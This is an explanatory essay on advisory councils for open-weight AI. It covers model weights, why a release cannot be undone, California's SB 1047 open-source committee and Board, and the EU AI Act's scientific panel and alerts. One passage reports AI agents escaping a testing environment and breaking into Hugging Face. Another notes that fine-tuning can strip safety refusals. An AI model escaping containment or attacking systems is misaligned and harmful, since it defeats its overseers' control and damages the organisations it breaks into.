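# Government advisory councils on safe and secure open-source AI

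## Open-weight models and what an advisory council can do about them

An advisory council on open-source AI is a group of people from outside government who advise it on AI models that anyone may download. The government can reject their advice. California's legislature proposed such a council in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill.

A government needs an advisory council when a developer is about to publish a capable new model and officials have a few weeks to form a view. The developer's engineers know the model best, but they want it released. Competitors may have commercial reasons to want it withheld. The officials may have nobody on staff who can judge either account, so they look for outside advice. They need that advice before the release because they cannot reverse it afterwards.

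### Weights, and who holds them

The developer publishes a file of numbers called weights. An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and the weights determine what that output will be. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on a huge number of examples and gradually adjusting the weights towards the behaviour it wants. For leading models this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model without paying for that training.

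The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* explains. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of the best-known open-weight models. Most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are closed.

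Closed models also allow different degrees of access. A developer can keep the weights and offer a chat application, an interface through which other people's software sends requests, or one through which customers fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it a little further on their own examples. It can also release the weights to vetted researchers first and to the public later. An adviser therefore has more options to recommend than publishing the weights or withholding them.

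Journalists and politicians often call any open-weight model "open-source AI". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objects to this. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that people be free to use, study, share and modify the system, and the organisation accuses companies of "openwashing" when they use the label for models whose licences restrict those freedoms. The developer must also supply the code and information about the training data, as well as the weights. In the definition's release-candidate wording, that information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

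People who accept a strict definition of open-source AI still disagree about how much training data developers must share. Some hold that outsiders get real transparency only from the full training data. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that developers often cannot legally share medical records or copyrighted text, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The Initiative considers a detailed description of the unshareable data enough.

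The definition of open-source AI could decide what a council is for. When volunteers checked models against the Open Source Initiative's definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. A council limited to models that meet the definition could therefore end up advising on research models but not on many of the models that people download. The definition also sets no safety requirements, which the Initiative treats as a separate matter. "Open-weight" is the better term when discussing risk, because anyone who has the weights can run and change the model.

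### What publication changes

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

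Taking down an open-weight model is only a partial remedy. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can remove a model, which stops many casual users from getting it but does little about copies already on other people's machines. A developer may also bypass such sites, as Mistral did when it released Mixtral over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Takedown requests probably work better against very large models, because their users tend to rent space in commercial data centres. Even so, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". An official who wrongly advises delay can therefore correct the mistake later, but one who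 wrongly advises release cannot.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor its use, because the weights run on hardware the user owns or rents. The developer of a closed model can see incoming requests, check who its customers are, and cut off those who break its rules. The *Background* chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, treats this loss of monitoring as both a benefit and a drawback. The same privacy that lets a hospital use the model without sending patient data to anyone also lets a criminal conceal plans, and no rule about the weights themselves will preserve the benefit while removing the drawback.

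Safeguards are of roughly two kinds. Some sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are built into the model, such as training to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process laborious. Thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safety training by accident.

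People also get around the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded requests, and some closed services allow fine-tuning that weakens refusals. But the developers can watch for this and fix it for every user at once.

It is less clear how many people could exploit a dangerous open-weight model. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that frontier risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also note that one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else. This only partly weakens their argument, because the recipients still need computers powerful enough to run the model.

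### The case for openness and the case for caution

Supporters of open weights argue that they let outside researchers look inside the model, which some safety research requires, and check the developer's claims. They also say that small firms can build on a strong model instead of paying to develop their own, which keeps power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Banks can keep their data on their own systems, they add, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their own use.

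The claim that open-weight models help defenders may be the most interesting, because it answers a safety concern with a safety benefit. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to CNN, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack and defend itself because the guardrails in closed models got in the way. This is one incident, but the problem seems general, because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. A defender who controls the model does not depend on an outside company to tell them apart.

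Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for open weights on the grounds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 companies among its signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the harm to innovation and liberty if government favours one kind of model over the other.

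Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for caution in July 2026 with an example from biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence against such a virus takes years even when things go well. If so, giving everyone the same model helps the attacker, who needs to succeed only once, before defences are ready. Amodei wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models.

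Companies on both sides have a financial interest in their position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and chip makers such as Nvidia, which signed the letter, gain when more models need chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they explain why a government might want to hear from people who sell neither closed models nor chips.

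The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The letter's point about closed models is a good reason to scrutinise them, but it doesn't settle whether publishing a particular set of weights is safe. Amodei is worried about what highly capable models could do in biology, which has little bearing on a small model that drafts legal letters. The two sides disagree about whether wide access to a very capable model helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ between fields. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, much faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. An adviser who gives one answer for all open-weight models has therefore probably not looked closely enough.

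### Advising, testing, regulating, enforcing

A council gives its opinion on what ought to happen. People easily mistake it for the other instruments a government might use on such a question. An evaluator tests a model and reports what it can do, a regulator makes rules that bind the developer, and an enforcer punishes a developer who breaks them.

Take an invented case. A company, Larkfield, announces that it will publish the weights of its new model on 1 June.

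The evaluator, a government laboratory, gets a copy of the model in April. Its staff fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as a hostile user would, and test how well it can break into a practice computer network. It gets in on a third of its attempts. The staff record only this result and how sure they are of it.

In May the council's members read the laboratory's findings alongside letters from hospitals and small security firms that want the model. They ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. They also ask what people would lose if the release were delayed, and whether network owners could use the time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploits. Then they advise the minister to seek a two-month delay, with early access for people who defend networks. The minister may accept this advice, set it aside or adopt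 only part of it.

In this story, the regulator has legal power to set conditions on a release. Its officials weigh the council's advice, hear Larkfield's objections and order the two months, so Larkfield is now legally required to do what the council only advised in May.

Larkfield publishes on 1 June anyway. The enforcer investigates, goes to court and wins a large fine, but the weights remain on thousands of hard drives.

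Punishment for a release like this can deter the next developer, but it repairs nothing, and so more depends on whatever happens before publication. That is the best argument for having a council at all. The story also shows how much the council leans on its neighbours. Without the laboratory, its members would have had to reason from Larkfield's own claims. Without the regulator, their advice would have reached Larkfield as a request, which a company with a reputation to protect might honour and another might not. (Real agencies often combine these roles, and then it helps to ask which one an official is performing at a given moment.)

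If Larkfield had been a foreign company outside the regulator's reach, the council could still have told its own government to expect the model in June and to get the hospitals' networks repaired by then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest because the models cross borders.

### Three jobs for one council

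A government might give a council any of three jobs. The first is to promote open development, for example by advising on public funding. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US government should pay developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would need advice on those standards. The second job is to guide developers on what to test before publishing, which material to leave out of the training data, and when to release in stages. The third is to warn the government when a particular release looks dangerous enough to delay, restrict or prepare for.

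Guidance is compatible with either promotion or warning, but promotion and warning are harder to combine. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter distinguishes three stances a government could take on open weights: restrict them, keep evaluating them while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. A council with a duty to promote starts from the third stance, but if it also has a duty to warn, it has to treat the matter as unsettled each time a new model appears.

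A council has an incentive not to issue warnings if its success is measured by how many open models are released and how many people use them. Its members will probably come largely from the community that builds these models, and they may lose friends or business for giving a warning. Developers will also speak more freely to a council that promotes their work than to one that might warn against it. The council will see the harm from a needless delay more easily than the harm from a bad release. A start-up that loses two months will complain, but the people a bad release would hurt can't be identified when the council makes its decision.

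There is still a case for having one council both promote open models and warn about their risks. A warning from people known to favour openness is hard to dismiss as hostility, and they may understand better than anyone how a model will spread after release. Most releases also raise no conflict between the two jobs. Tse and colleagues would limit special attention to open-weight models near the frontier and add no friction for the rest of the open ecosystem. A council that followed this division would spend most of the year on promotion and only a few weeks on warnings.

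Those few weeks are difficult, though, because researchers, small firms and network defenders most want the most capable open-weight model, which is also the one most likely to be dangerous. If Larkfield's model is the strongest yet, and the council has spent the past year urging Larkfield to publish it, the members who read the laboratory's report in May will be judging their own advice.

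## The open-source committee in California's SB 1047

California's open-source committee would mostly have avoided that conflict, because SB 1047, the bill that proposed it, gave it almost no work involving dangerous models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, mainly to put safety duties on the few companies that train the largest AI models. The committee was a small part of the bill, and the legislature removed it in August 2024, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

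### The promise and the text

In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised a council that would "advocate for and support" open-source AI, provided that its development was safe and secure. The release mentions the council in half a sentence, next to a rule about transparent pricing for cloud computing. It quotes scientists, start-up founders and a retired Air Force general praising the bill, but none of them mentions the council. Still, the wording suggests that the council's members would speak up for open-source developers while officials wrote the rules.

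The bill's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' safety certifications, write guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations. The Division also had to "appoint and consult with" an advisory committee for open-source AI, but it did not have to follow the committee's advice or give reasons for rejecting it. The text did not specify the committee's size or its members' qualifications and terms of office. The committee's listed tasks do not include the words "advocate" or "support".

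The bill defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that people may freely modify and redistribute. This definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it doesn't require developers to release training code or describe the training data. The committee could therefore have considered many open-weight models, though models whose licences restrict modification or redistribution might have fallen outside its remit.

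### Which models the committee could reach

By July 3, 2024, the bill had a slightly different name, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the committee's three tasks had reached their final wording. Two of them depend on terms the bill defined. A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, or one made by fine-tuning such a model very heavily. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

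The committee's first task was to issue guidelines for evaluating models, for use by developers of open-source models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms". The committee could do this in its own name instead of advising another body, but most of these developers had no duties under the bill and could have ignored the guidelines. The task was also somewhat circular, because a developer can't know that a model lacks the ability to cause critical harm until somebody has evaluated it. The guidelines would therefore have applied only after the most important evaluation was done. They might have helped a developer check a model's accuracy, for example, but not find out whether it could help someone make a weapon.

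The second task was to advise the Legislature on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that are not covered models. In the first version, this advice went to the Division. An Assembly committee redirected it to the Legislature in June, which made sense because the Division could not enact the law that a tax credit requires.

The committee's guidelines were limited by how dangerous a model was, and its tax credit recommendations by the model's size and cost, so a model could qualify for one but not the other. If a company spent $150 million training an open model that passed the compute threshold, and testers found nothing dangerous in it, the committee could have written guidelines for it but not recommended a tax credit. If another company spent $60 million on a model that turned out to be very good at breaking into the control systems of power stations,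 the committee could have recommended a tax credit for it but would have had no authority to write guidelines for testing it.

The drafters presumably expected the expensive models to be the dangerous ones, a reasonable guess in early 2024, when Wiener's office could describe the threshold as well above any existing system. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, acknowledged that a model with a tenth of the threshold's computing power might one day cause a critical harm, and that models at the threshold might turn out completely harmless. The bill as introduced had partly addressed this by also covering any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one above the threshold. Later versions relied on computing power and cost.

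Only the third task had no such limit. The committee was to advise the Division on "future policies and legislation impacting open-source artificial intelligence development", which could include policy on the most powerful models. This advice might have mattered a good deal, because the Division was to write guidance on preventing critical harms and, from 2027, to reset each year the compute thresholds that determined which models were covered. A committee that understood open development could have told the Division how a proposed threshold would affect a company that publishes its model weights.

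Even so, the committee's task concerned rules, and the text gave it no power to examine a particular model before release. The Division itself might have learned of a model's risks too late. Under the July text, a developer sent the Division its safety protocol, including its planned tests, before training began. It then had up to 30 days after first making the model available to certify that it had complied, and it reported the outcome of its risk assessment in an annual filing. In the Larkfield example, officials would have known in advance how the company meant to test its model, but Larkfield could have published the weights on 1 June and certified on 1 July. If the certificate had raised concerns, Larkfield could not have withdrawn the model as it could a closed one, because others could already have downloaded the weights.

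The bill gave the job of warning to a second advisory committee, which was to advise the Governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI and how to respond. The open-source committee would therefore not have had to raise the alarm about models it had encouraged. But the people most familiar with how open models spread might not have been there to advise the Governor when needed, and a state of emergency is late to start asking about a model's weights.

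### How the committee disappeared

Legislators' staff gave the open-source committee little attention. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 38-page analysis for a hearing in April, describes it in one bullet point. The summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrongly assigns it three duties: levying fees, drafting model jury instructions, and issuing the regulations that would redefine a covered model and so determine whom the law applied to. The full text, printed later in the same document, gives all three to the Division.

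In August Wiener amended the bill to remove the Division. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. He wrote that stakeholders had worried about too much institutional overhead, so the amendments moved the Division's three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The overview does not mention the open-source committee.

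The enrolled text, which both houses passed at the end of August and sent to the governor, contains no Division, open-source committee or committee on emergencies. It also omits the definition of an open-source model, presumably because the term had appeared only in the open-source committee's tasks.

Little of the committee's role survived. The Government Operations Agency had to consider input from "the open-source community" when it updated the thresholds and when it wrote rules for auditors. This kept a small part of the third task, but without a standing group to carry it out. The guidelines for harmless models and the advice on tax credits disappeared.

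| | Introduced, February 2024 | July 3, 2024 | Enrolled, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source committee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives its advice on incentives | Frontier Model Division | Legislature | Nobody |
| Board of Frontier Models | None | Five members, one from the open-source community | Nine members, one from the open-source community |
| What a developer must be able to shut down | The model with all copies and derivatives in "a person's" custody, control or possession | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only models and derivatives the developer controls |
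| When a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties | No fixed threshold | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |

The simplest explanation for the committee's removal is that it was part of the Division, which was eliminated, although someone may have wanted the committee itself gone. A practical lesson for someone designing a council may be that it can be lost when its parent office draws opposition, even if the council draws none that is visible. The committee might have survived the August amendments if the bill had placed it directly under the Government Operations Agency.

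### The Board of Frontier Models

The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor's desk did include a seat for open-source developers on the Board of Frontier Models. This seat is easy to confuse with the committee because both were proposed under SB 1047 and involved people from the open-source community.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the five-member Board and put the Division under it. The committee's amendments had just given the Division power over the compute thresholds and the accreditation of auditors, so one office would determine both which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The committee wanted several perspectives on the Board to keep the Division fair. The Governor would appoint one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, each subject to Senate confirmation.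 The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one member each.

The August amendments raised the number of members to nine. The Governor's appointees would now include an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, another in AI safety and a third in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker would choose two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose two members of any background. The open-source community kept its one seat, so its share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth.

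The Board's role also changed. It no longer had a Division to supervise, but the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance now needed its approval to take effect. The Board was therefore more than an advisory council, since it could block a new threshold.

For developers of powerful open-weight models, the open-source seat on the Board probably mattered more than the committee. The committee's strongest powers covered harmless models, and officials could ignore its advice on the rest. A Board member would have voted on rules for those other models. But one person can't easily represent university researchers, hobbyists, start-ups and a company the size of Meta, and the bill did not say who belonged to the open-source community. The enrolled text also barred Board members from having a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. This would have excluded many employees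 of the companies that publish the largest open-weight models, so the seat might well have gone to someone who had never released such a model.

### Shutdown, and copies that other people alter

The duties on covered models alarmed open-source developers. The first version of the bill required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it, unless they could show that the model would have no hazardous capability. A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession, but the text did not make clear which person. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and described it as reaching all copies on all computers.

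A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because the copies are on other people's machines. Under the broad reading, the duty would have stopped anyone from publishing a covered model's weights unless the model had first earned the exemption. The narrower reading, in which "a person" meant the developer, would have been harmless, but few companies would spend $100 million training a model and then rely on a court to choose that reading.

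In June, the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill's definition of shutdown so that it covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so the change excluded copies on other people's machines. The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy". The July wording still listed "a covered model" without the same limit, but the enrolled text added it there too, which gave critics what they had asked for on shutdown.

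Responsibility for altered copies was harder to assign. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, could cause a critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be responsible for uses they could not foresee or block. It argued, in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the user who intended the harm should be liable. That approach is good for most products but works less well for mass casualties, because someone who has released a pathogen can't compensate the victims, and only the developer could have acted before the weights became public.

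The bill assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to the amount of fine-tuning. A person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer, with the full set of duties. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. The threshold was nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered, and the privacy committee doubted that any developer could vouch for a model after that much change. According to leaked specifications, which the committee treated with some caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Yet OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to shift after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one for every 65 million in the reported original training.

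The committee's answer was to let the Division change the thresholds once more evidence came in. This would have helped with a badly chosen threshold, but not with the underlying problem that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Lowering the threshold would have shifted responsibility to hobbyists, while raising it would have left the original developer responsible for even larger changes.

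In August Wiener made several concessions. Nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The July text banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and Wiener changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The Attorney General could seek the largest civil penalties, which were a share of the cost of training, only for violations that did harm or created an imminent threat.

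The bill now also excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled, which is close to a test of marginal risk. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The original developer would not be responsible if the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

The enrolled bill seems to contain a drafting error involving the $10 million floor. It also used the figure in its definition of a derivative, so a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose refusals somebody had removed for a few hundred dollars. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and the bill still required developers to test for the effects of later modifications. The error suggests that an open-source committee might have contributed a lot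 just by reading the drafts.

### Optics or substance

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the August amendments "appear to be more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source communities. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed the institute, had said the bill would "shackle open-source development", the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported.

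Wiener responded to such criticism by saying that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive". According to the Carnegie Endowment, he argued more specifically that the bill got developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. He cited the $10 million threshold and the amendments that limited key duties to models the developer controls. Calvin added that the amendments moved CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to the University of California, where it would serve academic and open-source researchers who can't afford large-scale computing.

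Whether Wald was right depends on which open-source developers are considered. The amendments made a substantial difference for people who adapt other companies' models. Hardly any of them will ever spend $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning, so the bill would never have applied to nearly all of them. Academics got less, because the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded them in a later budget.

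The enrolled bill still posed a serious problem for a company that wanted to publish the weights of a covered model, because it required the company to assess what people could do with the model after modifying it, including by "removing safeguards". An open developer can't rely on safeguards that other people can remove, so if the modified model could help cause mass casualties, reasonable care might well mean keeping the weights private.

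Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critic's newsletter post, concluded that the bill's liability provisions would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" at the future frontier. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* had made a similar complaint about the July version. This seems a fair reading of how the bill would have affected a dangerous model. It is less clear that this counts against the bill, since the same test would have left a developer free to publish a very large model that stays harmless when modified. Someone who thinks that wide access to the most capable models mainly helps defenders will still see the bill as a bad trade-off.

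Wald's charge was stronger on one point than he may have realised. The amendments that added protections for open-source developers also deleted the only body in the bill devoted to them, a committee that could have told the state every year where the rules were going wrong. The bill's supporters might reply that a vote on the Board was better than a committee, and that the critics had complained about bureaucracy.

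### The veto and what followed

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

This objection conflicts with the one from open-source developers. The $100 million threshold excluded cheap, dangerous models, but it also exempted nearly all open-source developers. A law that dropped the threshold and screened all models for danger would have to cover the small developers whom Wald and Li wanted to protect. Newsom's criticism of the threshold is sound, but it gives open-source developers little reason to expect that they would prefer the alternative.

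Newsom then sought outside advice from a group of academics and policy experts that included Li. In June 2025 the group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that independent parties evaluate models, and that the state collect incident reports. Li, one of the bill's best-known open-source critics, thus had more influence on California's next step than the proposed committee did, although the group was temporary and had only one report to write.

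California enacted SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, in September 2025. The law relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whom Wiener's office quoted in support, said it would "make sure we have information about risks from this technology". SB 53 does not include the shutdown requirement that had worried open-source developers in SB 1047.

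SB 53 did not revive the open-source committee or the Board of Frontier Models, but it kept a duty to consider input from the open-source community, among others. That duty falls on the state's Department of Technology when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Developers can submit their views, but the department decides whom to ask and how much weight to give the answers.

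## Setting a council's powers and choosing its members

California's drafters gave their open-source committee three tasks but almost no rules. A fuller law would have to specify whom the council advises, whether it can open inquiries on its own initiative, what material it can request, whether its advice is published, whether officials must respond in writing, and how its members are chosen. The European Union is the best worked example because its law answers most of these questions, although its two advisory bodies cover AI in general and open models are only part of their work.

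The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and general-purpose models, set up two advisory bodies, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and the member states coordinate through an AI Board. The scientific panel consists of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The advisory forum is much larger and includes companies, academics and campaign groups, who may represent their own interests.

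### Whom the council advises

A council that advises a legislature can propose measures that only a legislature can enact, such as a tax credit, but it can't expect an answer in the few weeks before a model's release. A minister can act faster but may lose interest or lose office. Advice on a particular model is most useful to the office that applies the rules. The danger is that the council comes to depend on that office and disappears if the office does, as happened to California's committee when the Frontier Model Division disappeared.

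The EU's two bodies advise different institutions. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the scientific panel advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It also helps develop ways to test models and assists national authorities when they ask. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act.

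The panel also depends partly on the AI Office for administrative support. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, the AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly supply its secretariat. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel can't adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. This gives the experts staff who know which decisions are coming, but the office they are supposed to alert organises much of their work. A drafter could keep the benefit and reduce the dependence by also giving the council a small budget and one or two staff of its own.

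### Who may start an inquiry

Officials tend to use advice they have asked for. A council that works only on request is also less likely to spend a long time on one member's favourite subject. But officials won't ask about a risk they haven't noticed, and they may avoid asking about one that would embarrass them.

The forum may prepare opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them, while the panel's members may decide at any time to prepare a warning on their own initiative. The EU's ethics advisers were already a precedent for this, since they work either on request or on their own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

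The way the Commission pays panel members limits the panel's freedom in practice. Members receive a fee for leading or contributing to a task that the AI Office has requested. If a member spends three weeks working out whether a new open-weight model is dangerous without a request from the AI Office, the rules provide for travel expenses but no fee. Most members have other jobs, so a drafter who wants a council to investigate risks on its own initiative should probably set aside money for work that officials did not request.

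### The qualified alert

The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard, but a reasonable one, because an alert starts an inquiry and imposes nothing on the developer.

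A majority of all the panel's members must vote for the alert, which means 31 people on a panel of 60, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel may soften this by including a silence procedure in its rules, under which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact for the model's developer. That contact is easy to supply for a company like OpenAI, but harder when someone has anonymously uploaded a modified model with its refusals removed.

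The AI Office can then ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. It can then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself, or ask the developer to take measures, and three panel members advise it on these steps. If it decides to take none of these steps, it closes the alert.

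The alert leaves the decision with officials, so the panel remains an advisory body. Unlike ordinary advice, an alert guarantees a decision by a known date.

Two weeks is quick for a government but slow for a model like Larkfield's, which is due for publication on 1 June. If the panel first wants documents from the company, the AI Office may take two weeks to consider that request and another two to consider the alert that follows. With one week for Larkfield to answer and one for the panel to debate and vote, six weeks could pass before the AI Office decides to act. If the panel skipped the documents and sent an alert on suspicion alone, the process would take about three weeks. Either way, an alert that arrives in late May is too late if the AI Office needs a month to test the model.

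The European Commission's AI Office also has few safety staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and they also have to monitor every other large model.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

An alert can matter more to an open-source developer than to a closed one, because it may cost the developer a legal exemption.

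The AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights and basic information about the model are public. The other two duties still apply. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

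artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes two ways a model can enter that category. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission may also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as its dataset size and number of users. An alert from the panel can lead to such a designation.

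A company might train an open model with half the threshold's computing power and be exempt from most of the paperwork. If the panel then finds that the model is unusually good at attacking computer networks, it can alert the Commission, which can designate the model. The developer then loses the exemption and must also test the model against hostile use, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

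This arrangement partly addresses Governor Newsom's complaint about the size threshold in SB 1047. The compute threshold covers the obvious cases automatically, and the experts can add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

It was not built around open weights, though. A duty to protect a model from theft has little purpose once anyone may download it. Reporting incidents is hard for a developer who can't see how people use the model. And if the Commission designates the model after publication, the new duties bind the developer, but copies already downloaded remain in circulation. An open-source council could help by telling officials, before a model is released, which duties its developer can still carry out afterwards.

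### What the council may ask to see

A council with no right to information has to rely on press releases and whatever else developers choose to share. But an unlimited right would mean that members could read their competitors' trade secrets, and it would give developers good reason to keep anything sensitive out of writing. It would also create a security risk, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen is itself dangerous.

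In the EU, a panel member leading a task may ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if at least a third of the panel agrees, which is 20 people on a panel of 60. The member has to show that the task can't be done without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Commission's AI Office weighs the request against the developer's need to protect its trade secrets and decides within two weeks. If it agrees, only the member leading the task and the named contributors may read the documents, for a limited time and after explaining how they will keep them safe.

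Most of these safeguards seem sensible, but the rule on who may request information is a weak point. The panel can start an inquiry without permission, but the request has to come from a member whom officials have appointed to lead a task. Members who start work on an alert by themselves may therefore find that none of them is entitled to make it. A drafter could fix this by letting the council choose its own lead member for work it begins itself.

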